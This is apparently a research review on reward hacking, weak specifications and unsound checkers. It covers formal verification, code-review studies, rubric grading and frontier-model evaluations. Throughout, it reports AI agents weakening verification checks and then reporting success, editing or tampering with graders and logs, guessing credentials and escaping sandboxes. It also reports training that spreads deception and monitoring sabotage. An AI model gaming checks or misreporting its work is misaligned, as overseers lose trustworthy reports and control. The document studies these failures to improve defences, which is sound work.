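Philipp describes the FrodoKEM error as a case of a correct proof of a wrong specification. More precisely, the proofs for that component established only that the code would not crash in certain ways, and nobody had specified what the packing should produce. Both errors are cases of insufficient checks, because the published standards define the right answer and someone could have formalized it. Ordinary tests compared the output with an outside source and so caught what the proofs had missed.

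The agent also tried to weaken the checks. Early on, it couldn't prove some conditions in an encryption module, so it used a command that makes the verifier assume them, and reported success. Philipp found this in review and banned the practice. The agent then excluded code from verification in many places. An automatic ban on such exclusions would not work, because some code, such as network access, has to stay outside the verified part. This is a case of an unsound checker, because the agent could switch off conditions that would otherwise have remained unproved.

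### Measuring how much a specification demands

People also write specifications that omit important behaviour. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral et al., 2026) describes a study of IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. The researchers disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, and the system still verified.

*DafnyCert* measures this kind of weakness. Let $Q(x, y)$ mean that the postcondition permits output $y$ for input $x$. The permitted outputs are

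$$A_S(x) = \{y : Q(x, y)\}.$$

A specification is strong if this set has exactly one member for every permitted input, and weak if it has more than one for some input. By this measure, the textbook definition of the median is weak.

The tool proves that a specification is strong by calling the program twice on the same input and having Dafny prove, using only the specification, that the outputs agree. It proves that a specification is weak by altering the program, keeping the altered versions (mutants) that still verify, and searching for an input on which a mutant and the original differ. One program computed how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its postcondition required only a non-negative number. A mutant that always returned 0 also verified, although the original returned 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

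Silva and colleagues applied this to 3,910 verified programs from two collections and found that 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications. The 85% isn't an estimate for verified software in general, because one collection was built by asking a language model for both a weak and a strong specification of each problem. It is more informative that 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong in that collection's single-program files were weak. In the other collection, where people assigned the labels, 19 specifications labelled strong were weak, out of 218 programs. A weak specification is not always a mistake, since a request for any shortest route between two cities may have several good answers.

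Proof coverage is a test that takes less work and records which lines of the program and which parts of the specification the proof used. If the proof didn't use a line, that line could change without breaking the proof, so the specification may not constrain it. *ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) compared this measure with human labels on 252 programs. The measure classed no strong postcondition as weak, but 21 of the 205 it classed as strong were weak according to the labels. Proof coverage also reveals proofs that rest on contradictory preconditions, which let a verifier derive false statements such as 2 = 3.

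Coverage did worse on the larger set, where 393 of the 805 specifications it classed as strong were weak. A proof can use every line of a program and still establish a property that is too loose. For instance, the ladder program's loop might contribute to a proof that the answer is non-negative, which doesn't show that the answer is right.

Even a certified strong specification can be wrong. Suppose the postcondition for the median task requires the entry at position $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ of the sorted list, counting from zero. This specification is strong because it determines exactly one output for every non-empty list, and the middle-element program satisfies it. But for [1, 3, 5, 9] it requires 5, so a correct median program, which returns 4, would fail to verify. *DafnyCert* includes a real specification that people had labelled weak because it didn't capture the task. The tool proved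 that it was strong, and inspection confirmed that it required one definite behaviour, but not the one the task described.

### Proof checkers as rewards

*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trained models with Dafny's verifier as the checker. Each model received a finished program and had to add a specification. It earned reward if the result was valid Dafny code and the verifier could prove that the program met the specification. The verifier should never accept a false statement, though it may fail to prove a true one.

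The models learned to write specifications that were easy to prove. One output included the postcondition that −1.111 equals −1.111, and another required a list to have a length of at least zero. Yan and colleagues then added a further reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. With $P$ for preconditions and $Q$ for postconditions, the verifier had to prove that

$$P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow P_{\text{new}} \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (Q_{\text{new}} \Rightarrow Q_{\text{ref}}).$$

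The first condition means that the new specification permits every input the reference permits. The second means that, on those inputs, any output that satisfies the new postcondition also satisfies the reference postcondition. If the reference requires the average of the two middle entries, the textbook definition of the median would fail the second condition.

| Model and training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
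|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, fine-tuning only | 48.0% | 26.6% |
| With the verification reward | 85.2% | 30.7% |
| With the comparison added | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| 14 billion parameters, fine-tuning only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| With the verification reward | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| With the comparison added | 85.9% | 55.3% |

The verification reward raised the larger model's rate of verified outputs by about 30 points, but it raised the share of sufficiently strong specifications by only three. The paper reports that this share fell as training continued with only the verification reward, which is reward hacking in the strict sense. The proofs were valid, but the checks were insufficient, and adding another check improved the result at every model size.

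The comparison did not eliminate weak specifications. Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures from a 3-billion-parameter model trained with it. They classed 60 (52%) as weak, 51 (44%) as impossible for Dafny to verify, and 4 (3.5%) as trivial. These figures don't measure how common trivial specifications are under a proof reward alone, because the added comparison penalized them. The 52% may also be too high, because that group includes cases where the comparison itself failed to parse.

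This remedy depends on good references, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them and nobody reviewed them individually. If a reference required only a non-negative answer, a new specification that required the same would earn full reward. The many weak specifications labelled strong in *DafnyCert* suggest this is a realistic concern.

### Misstated theorems

In mathematics, the specification is the theorem's statement, and translating it into Lean can change its meaning. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 is 0, and so is any number divided by zero. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks for such problems on five sets of theorems and their later versions. They got 4,833 warnings and proved 398 of the faults, including false statements and theorems with impossible premises. These counts include repeats across versions, so they don't give an error rate.

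One theorem was meant to state that a number was the smallest period of a sequence. The translation required that no smaller number be a period, but zero always counted as a period, so nothing could satisfy the premises, and any conclusion followed from them.

Repeated failure to prove a statement can be a sign that it is false. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize statistical learning theory, describes three false statements that repeated AI review had missed. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposing bigger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. When a statement is too easy, the proof succeeds, so there is no such warning. *AI4SLT* therefore calls a successful proof of a misstated goal the most dangerous failure.

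*Formal Conjectures* has fixed 291 misstatements in its collection, which now holds 7,559 statements. It regularly runs automated provers on the collection, and most of the resulting proofs and disproofs reveal misstatements. In an audit of 100 statements, at least 14 were unfaithful to their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Only the three weaker statements could give a prover undeserved credit. *OEIS Open* (2026) argues that conjectures about integer sequences are less prone to misstatement because they mostly involve whole numbers and simple operations.

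Sometimes the original question is unclear, and people have to choose a reading of it because the kernel can only check a proof of the version it is given. Problem 728 in a catalogue of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions was vague when an AI system called Aristotle proved one version of it in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that nobody could tell whether Erdős had meant that version. Participants in an online forum then agreed on a reading, and the next day a mathematician used GPT-5.2 Pro to extend the argument to it.

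Formalization can also improve the statement of a problem. Several attempts to state Erdős problem 978 in Lean showed that the original wording needed extra conditions, which the catalogue now includes. For problem 124, the error was in the Lean statement, which included an unintended extra assumption. Aristotle's proof never used the assumption, so it still held for the intended problem.

### Results checked against earlier statements

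Once people agree on a statement, a machine-checked proof largely settles whether it is true. This matters for mathematics by AI because informal arguments have often been wrong. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind effort on the Erdős problems in which reviewers judged only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions to be meaningfully correct. The paper also reports Lean proofs, without placeholders, of all seven main theorems from two AI-assisted papers on these problems.

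The best protection against misstatement is to write the statement before anyone has a proof. *Formal Conjectures* already included the Jacobian conjecture, about when polynomial maps can be reversed, and the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. After mathematicians announced solutions in 2026, Lean proofs using the existing statements confirmed that the conjecture is false and that the structure exists.

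For its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, OpenAI also used the collection's existing statement, with only technical changes such as different notation. The proof shows that a solution can break down in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid. This establishes two of the four alternatives in the official statement of the Millennium Prize problem. The collection's statement could still contain a mistake, but nobody could have weakened it to suit the proof.

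## Reviews of work that passed the checks

To find out whether a test suite or specification left out something people want, researchers ask a person or a judge that played no part in the reward to review the quality of work that passed. These reviews are the main evidence on uncheckable intent, because reviewers can object to things that nobody listed in advance. Reviewers also find many ordinary bugs, so their reasons for rejecting work matter more than how often they reject it.

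### Would a maintainer merge it?

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge into its code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mixed in 47 fixes that people had written and the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

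The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human fixes. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the models' test pass rates, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, which is a problem for the study. Their own projects had already merged all of these fixes, so the reviewers disagreed with an earlier decision about a third of the time. This is partly because the issues were old and the reviewers couldn't run the project's usual automated checks. Dividing the acceptance rate for AI patches by 0.68 to correct for this relies on a guess that the reviewers would wrongly reject good AI patches at the same rate as good human ones.

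The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and gave about 85% of the human fixes a rating of 80% or higher. When METR counted any patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores. Strictness about finishing touches therefore can't explain most of the gap.

METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on the models' abilities, because the models had one attempt, while a human developer can revise a patch after feedback. But for training, the single attempt matters, because a reward based on these tests would have reinforced all 265 patches.

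The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't resolve the issue, had bugs, or broke other code. These are cases of insufficient checks, since a person who can describe the misbehaviour can usually write a test for it. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards, and these are harder to classify.

The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional faults among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

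### Turning objections into checks

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to write down such objections. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task specifying what would make them merge a change. A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as a blocker. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

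| What the maintainer wants | How FrontierCode checks it | Failure if a reward omits it |
|---|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Tests, which a language model can adapt to the patch's own function names | Insufficient checks |
| It builds, follows formatting rules and breaks nothing | Ordinary commands | Insufficient checks |
| The model's own tests mean something | They must fail on the old code | Insufficient checks |
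| It changes only what it needs to | Limits on files and lines, sometimes with a language model's judgement | Mostly insufficient checks |
| It is readable, idiomatic and well designed | A language model reads the patch | Uncheckable intent, unless the model counts as a checker |

Most of the list has turned out to be testable. A cap on changed lines can largely check whether a change stays within scope, even though that sounds like a matter of taste. The last row is the exception, but some of the objections in it become testable once a maintainer explains them.

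In one task, a single helper function was supposed to print every warning in a C++ project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and wrote the others directly to the standard error stream. The user sees the same text either way, but the benchmark fails the patch because if someone later changes where the helper sends its output, the other lines will still go to standard error. No test of the program's current output could catch this, but a test could redirect the helper to a file and check for the whole message there. This objection is therefore a case of insufficient checks, at least for anyone who thinks of that change. No such test exists for the broader aim that the code should cope with whatever changes come later.

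Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6%, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%, and the open model Kimi K3 scored 17.7%, down from 44.2%. These scores are not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. Either a plain bug or poor design can produce a zero, so the scores don't show how much of the shortfall comes from problems that ordinary tests would miss.

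The new version puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the request doesn't state but a competent developer would infer. For example, a user might report a bug in one part of the code that also exists in a parallel part. A patch that fixes only the reported bug satisfies the request as written, but a second test would check the unstated requirement to fix the other one.

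Human approval was also fallible. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition's audits frequently found edge cases that the merged versions mishandled, and one merged change contained a security vulnerability.

### Right answers from invalid reasoning

Checkers in mathematics usually test only the final answer, so a reviewer can examine the reasoning that precedes it. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards that depended only on the final answer, then took four of its solutions to each of 170 problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways that flawed reasoning had led to a correct answer, and four doctoral students trained in advanced mathematics reviewed and classified the solutions.

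| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored condition | Divides by x without ruling out zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | Tries n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserts the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes down the correct value after a confused derivation | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
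| Error that doesn't matter | Finds −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

The counts show which faults occur but not how often a right answer rests on unsound reasoning. To estimate that, Mang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, after finding that it agreed well with the human annotators (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). They gave the trained model 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. It reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of the problems, but produced at least one solution that the judge accepted as validly reasoned on only 26.7%. One mistaken approval by the judge is enough to credit a problem, and with so many attempts the 26.7% is more likely too high than too low.

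Stronger models also do this, though less often. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions on which the small model had reached the right answer only through invalid reasoning, and human annotators judged one solution per question from each of four leading models of 2025. The annotators found invalid reasoning in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Choosing the questions this way inflates these rates. The annotators also sometimes struggled to judge o4-mini's solutions because they were so terse.

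*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts correct and wrong steps in 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. In solutions with a correct answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong and would have earned the same positive reward as the correct steps. In solutions with a wrong answer, about half of the steps were correct and would have been penalized.

None of this is a failure for someone who needs only the number. But a developer training a model already has the number in the answer key, and wants a model that can solve problems whose answers nobody has supplied. A checker that checks only the answer tests too little for that purpose.

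On this view, some faults matter much more than others. Dividing by x without ruling out zero will often work on the next problem, but cancelling sixes almost never will. Miracle steps look especially unlikely to work on other problems. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other faults. They suspect that the model had memorised many of these answers before training, but the evidence is only correlational.

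A complete proof in Lean would rule out all six faults, so none of them is evidence that the intent can't be checked, though someone would first have to formalize each problem. Mang and colleagues tried an easier repair. They had Gemini write a marking scheme for each problem and trained a small model to score whole solutions with it. Training on those scores instead of the final answer cut miracle steps from 175 to 50 by Gemini's count and raised the 26.7% to 62.6%. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions became longer. The scorer added the missing check but was sometimes unsound itself, since 17.6% of the solutions to which it gave full marks still had invalid reasoning.

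### What a rubric leaves out

For open-ended questions, which have no answer key, the strongest evidence comes from the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues with medical and scientific rubrics. They use two comparisons to separate the grader's mistakes from the rubric's omissions. They find mistakes by keeping the rubric and replacing the grader with a panel of three stronger models, and omissions by keeping the panel and removing the rubric.

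For the grader's mistakes, they look at the criteria that a model has just learned to satisfy. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the grader credits criterion $k$ now but didn't at the last checkpoint, let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject that credit, and let $w_k$ be the criterion's weight. The exploitation rate is

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

If the grader newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

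Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, implied a point without stating it, or were on roughly the right topic.

The rubric's omissions became visible when the panel of three models judged answers without it. After medical training with the stronger grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model had gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

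A stronger grader still reduced the drop in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Some of the drop remained because the stronger grader applied the rubric more faithfully, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Over training, the share of "contain this" criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers also became longer and made more false claims.

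Mahmoud and colleagues say this explanation rests on correlations. They haven't yet trained a model on rubrics with more penalties, the experiment that would best show how much of the gap comes from insufficient checking. Some of it surely does, since a length limit is easy to add and anyone could have written the criterion "makes no false medical claims", even if it is hard to grade.

The reviewers in this experiment were language models. On individual criteria, they agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another in comparable studies. This agreement supports the exploitation rate more than it supports the preferences given without a rubric, because the reviewers could share a bias toward short answers that patients and doctors don't have.

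Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers when the rubric is hidden. This difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric. It closely tracked the panel's rubric scores and showed when training with the weak grader had stopped helping. But because it measures how well the model has learned the rubric, it cannot detect what the rubric omits.

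*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also found that reward diverged from an independent measure of quality, with the gap on a set of hard medical questions growing from 29% to as much as 44%. It suggests leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that a model can't rely on a template that satisfies them all. This may well make the existing criteria harder to exploit, but it too can't make up for a criterion that nobody wrote.

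### Can intent be written down in full?

So many of these objections have an obvious test that one might doubt whether any intent is uncheckable. Lahiri makes the best case for this doubt, although he isn't writing about rewards. He proposes formalizing intent piece by piece, starting where a request is most likely to be misread and adding detail only where reliability is worth the effort. If every intention can eventually be turned into a check, then the intent we call uncheckable is intent that nobody has written a check for yet.

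His main example is TiCoder, a tool that generates several candidate programs for a request, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user about the results. Suppose someone asks for a program that finds the shared elements of two lists. The tool asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, it discards every program that keeps repeats. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the effect is large.

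The opposing view is that people discover some of their wishes only when they see an output that violates them. Mahmoud and colleagues support this view by arguing that it is possible to finish a list of what an answer should contain, but not a list of every way in which it might be misleading, bloated or overconfident. They also point to work suggesting that rubrics written before training miss faults that emerge as the model changes. FrontierCode's procedure fits this view. The experts were working on their own code, but Lu and colleagues still had each of them play a lazy or hostile programmer, and had Devin look for further tricks, to expose gaps in the criteria the expert had just written.

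Taken one at a time, the cases support Lahiri's view. A developer could have written a check for each of the functional bugs that METR's maintainers found, the unfixed parallel bug, the stray warning lines and the six faults in mathematics. But a developer has to choose the checks before the outputs exist, and the stray warning lines show how much foresight that can take. TiCoder has the same difficulty because it works by showing people outputs. If every candidate program silently drops missing sensor readings, the candidates agree, and nothing prompts the tool to ask the user about missing readings. Lahiri lists as an unsolved problem how to find the right questions without generating huge numbers of candidates.

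As people add checks, less of what they intend goes unchecked, but at any given time some of it still does, and training can push a model towards whatever the current checks miss. The amount left unchecked probably depends on the task, and should be close to nothing for a sorting function and a good deal for medical advice.

Requirements such as readable code or a relevant answer are hard to test even when stated. FrontierCode and the rubric experiments use a language model to judge them, but that model can also be an unsound checker. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the tricks that work on such judges.

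Both sides assume there is an intent to formalize. Lahiri treats the user as the only authority on whether a specification is right, which works when there is one user. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the fixes that their own projects had merged. If two maintainers of the same project would disagree about a patch, a check can encode either one's standard. Someone has to choose between those standards before anyone can say whether the checker was wrong.

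## Reports of hacking in frontier models

Companies train their largest models on private tasks with private checkers, so outsiders depend on what developers report about training and on tests of the finished models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a model receives no reward for its score on an outside evaluation, so cheating on one is evidence about training only if the model learned to cheat in training. METR thinks it did, because METR's tasks presumably resemble the ones developers train on.

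### Inside training runs

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports how often models cheated during training. Another Claude model read episodes sampled at every training step, flagged those in which the model being trained tried to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials, and judged whether the attempt had earned reward. On a large family of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 earned reward by cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Attempts were far more common, at roughly 20% to 28% of episodes on the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models.

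The models looked for hidden tests, among other things, so programs must have set at least some of these rewards. Hacking therefore occurs with verifiable rewards in the largest training runs. But these rates cover only one form of hacking. The classifier isn't designed to flag a patch that passes incomplete tests without fixing the bug, because such a patch takes nothing from outside the task. The 0.06% therefore can't be compared with the 6.9% of wrong fixes that Rajan found in one training set. Mythos 5.1's rate stayed roughly level throughout training, so there is no sign that the reward was making the kind of cheating the classifier flags more common.

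The same training run had worse problems on graphical desktop tasks. Some of these tasks opened on a login screen but gave the model no credentials, and training rewarded it for guessing them. Anthropic built new test tasks with the same obstacle, and every Claude model it tested looked for a way to log in on every attempt. On other unfamiliar desktop tasks, Mythos 5.1 hacked about 15% of the time, for instance by searching for answer files. Anthropic concludes that this behaviour spread from the faulty tasks. That is plausible, but without a comparison model trained on repaired tasks, nobody can tell how much of the behaviour the faulty tasks caused.

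Anthropic audited all its desktop tasks, found that around half rewarded hacking or made it possible, and removed those tasks from later runs. Its earlier checks had missed the problem partly because they used older, weaker models. Similarly, a weaker attacker had found fewer hackable tasks in SWE-bench.

By the repair test, that half probably includes two different failures. A task that rewards a guessed password has insufficient checks, because it tests only the result, and somebody could add a rule about how the model gets in. A task that lets the model alter the grading software has an unsound checker.

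### Habits that spread beyond the task

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the effects of training models in coding environments from the company's production training, where a cheat that passed the checks earned reward. According to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), models that learned to cheat also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback then removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

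Inoculation prompting worked better. During training, the prompt tells the model that hacking is allowed, so a model that hacks is following instructions, and the reward no longer reinforces disobedience. Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why this works and that later work found gaps in the method. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it only alongside other defences. It doesn't fix any of the three failures, since the checker still accepts the same outputs, but the model picks up fewer bad habits from them.

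Rogero also describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research on what OpenAI's o3 does when a person's instructions conflict with what a grader would reward. The model strongly favoured satisfying the grader, and did so more as training progressed. This is better evidence of an effect of training than any test of a finished model, though it doesn't show which tasks caused the behaviour.

### Tests of finished models

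In June 2025, METR reported that an early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests this was because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, but those tasks may also have been harder. On one RE-Bench task, the model eventually hacked in every run. Its hacks included returning answers that the scoring program had already computed and altering the scoring program to give full marks.

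METR probably missed some hacks. It looked for them by inspecting unusually high scores and by having a language model read the transcripts. When it used both methods on the same runs of an older model, it found five hacks in total, of which only two were found by both methods.

OpenAI's o3 didn't seem to misunderstand what people wanted. When METR asked it whether one of its hacking plans matched the user's intention, it answered no ten times out of ten. On another task, it planned to hack in 80% of runs, and adding "Please do not cheat" to the prompt did not change the rate. When the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer likely intended, the rate was 95%, though with 20 runs per prompt this difference could easily be chance. The intent in these cases was easy to state, but the scoring program didn't enforce it.

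METR's results from 2026, which Rogero summarises, vary just as widely. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its runs on tasks from an early version of one benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on METR's main suite of software tasks that METR did not consider the results a robust measure of its abilities.

### Tests that contradict the task

On an ordinary task, a correct program both follows the instructions and passes the tests, so a pass doesn't show whether the model was trying to follow the instructions or just pass the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) separates these aims by changing the tests until they contradict the instructions. For example, if the task is to return the median and a changed test expects 9 for the list [9, 1, 5], a correct function returns 5 and fails. The accepted set and the specified set no longer overlap, so every program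 that passes violates the specification.

Zhong and colleagues made two versions of each task. The "one-off" version changes one expected value in the tests. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it, so that the same call must return, for example, both 5 and 9. The prompt told models to prioritize the written task over the tests, and its strictest form also told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong. For the software tasks, taken from SWE-bench Verified, they discarded any altered test that either the original fix or an unchanged program could pass.

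GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off software tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions of short programming problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench.

The one-off figure may overstate how often the model knowingly cheated. A programmer who finds a test that disagrees with the description might reasonably assume that the description is out of date. Training could encourage the same assumption, since Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of the tasks in one training set had tests that rejected reasonable fixes. On such tasks, a model would earn more reward by following the tests over the description. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it works less well for the conflicting version, where the tests contradict each other.

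Instructions and the option to stop made a large difference:

| Change | Tasks (conflicting version) | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Short problems | 92% to 1% | Over 85% to 33% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | Software tasks | 54% to 9% | 49% to 12% |

METR's warnings had hardly affected o3. The results may differ because METR only told the model not to cheat, while Zhong and colleagues also gave it the option to stop when it got stuck. That option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1, however.

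These tasks have an unsound checker by the repair test, because correcting the expected value would fix them. The benchmark therefore measures how a model responds to an obviously wrong test, not how often real training tasks contain one.

Anthropic has run similar tests. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's hacking rate on impossible coding problems as 37.5%, or 20% with a prompt that discouraged hacking. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%. On impossible desktop tasks, the same kind of prompt lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the prompt (31.6%) than without it (24%). These problems differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so the two sets of percentages don't form a single trend.

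### Tampering with the grader

Some of the hacks in these reports changed the checker itself. Let $V$ be the checker as its author wrote it, with $V(y) = 1$ if it accepts output $y$, and let $S$ be the set of outputs with the property that it is meant to test. The checker is sound if

$$V(y) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; y \in S.$$

This guarantee assumes that $V$ is the program that runs. If an output $y$ can alter the grading software, a different program, $V_y$, sets the reward, and it may accept incorrect outputs even if $V$ is sound. This applies even to a bug-free proof checker if the model can overwrite its verdict.

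By the repair test, tampering therefore belongs with unsound checkers, because the remedy is to make sure that the original checker runs unaltered.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), separates exploiting a judge's blind spots from altering tests, logs or tools. This distinction helps engineers because a blind spot calls for a better judge, while tampering calls for better isolation. Both repairs, though, restore a check that someone already intended.

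In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only, which stopped models from passing by editing them. This had been the Claude models' main method. Models could still write code that treated the tested inputs as special cases. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but it also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks.

Read-only files don't protect the rest of the grading system. METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI agents that had broken out of a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents worked together for days on getting the scorer to accept cheats, and that they tried to tamper with logs. This happened in an evaluation, so it doesn't show what training rewarded, but it means that developers can't assume capable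 agents will leave the scorer alone.

### Lower rates in newer models

Several reports from late 2026 give lower rates of hacking for newer models. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counted the apparent passes on SWE-bench Pro that broke the rules. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's results on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of these scenarios only by breaking out.

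| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro passes that broke the rules | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| SWE-bench Pro passes that broke the rules | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Scenarios in which the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox | Claude Mythos 5: 39% | Claude Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan, an outside AI security company, tested models on 25 scenarios in December. GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Models from several other developers hacked in more than 10%.

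The drops are too large to be noise, but they have more than one possible explanation. Developers may have repaired their training tasks, as Anthropic did. The models may also have become better at recognising tests. According to Help Net Security, suspicion of being evaluated appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. METR warned in 2025 of a third possibility. If developers penalise the hacks that a monitor catches, training also favours hacks that the monitor misses, so the measured rate falls whether models hack less or hack undetected.

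The rate of hacking depends heavily on the opportunities a test offers, so no single test gives an overall rate. Claude Fable 5 broke the rules in 73% of its apparent passes on SWE-bench Pro, but in none of the 295 apparent passes that *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* compared on MCP Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. *CheatBench* (2026), which averages ten categories of cheating, including flattery of the user, concluded in September that frontier models still cheat often.

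The effect of task difficulty on hacking varies between studies. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), models guessed the answer on 2.2% of easy science problems and 37.4% of the hardest. In ImpossibleBench, models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, perhaps because cheating also requires some understanding of the code.

Figures from ordinary use are even harder to compare. Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce, which looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened monitoring. It classed nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe cases. Anthropic found its model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored inside the company. The first figure counts whole sessions and the second counts single responses, and no checker sets a reward in either setting.

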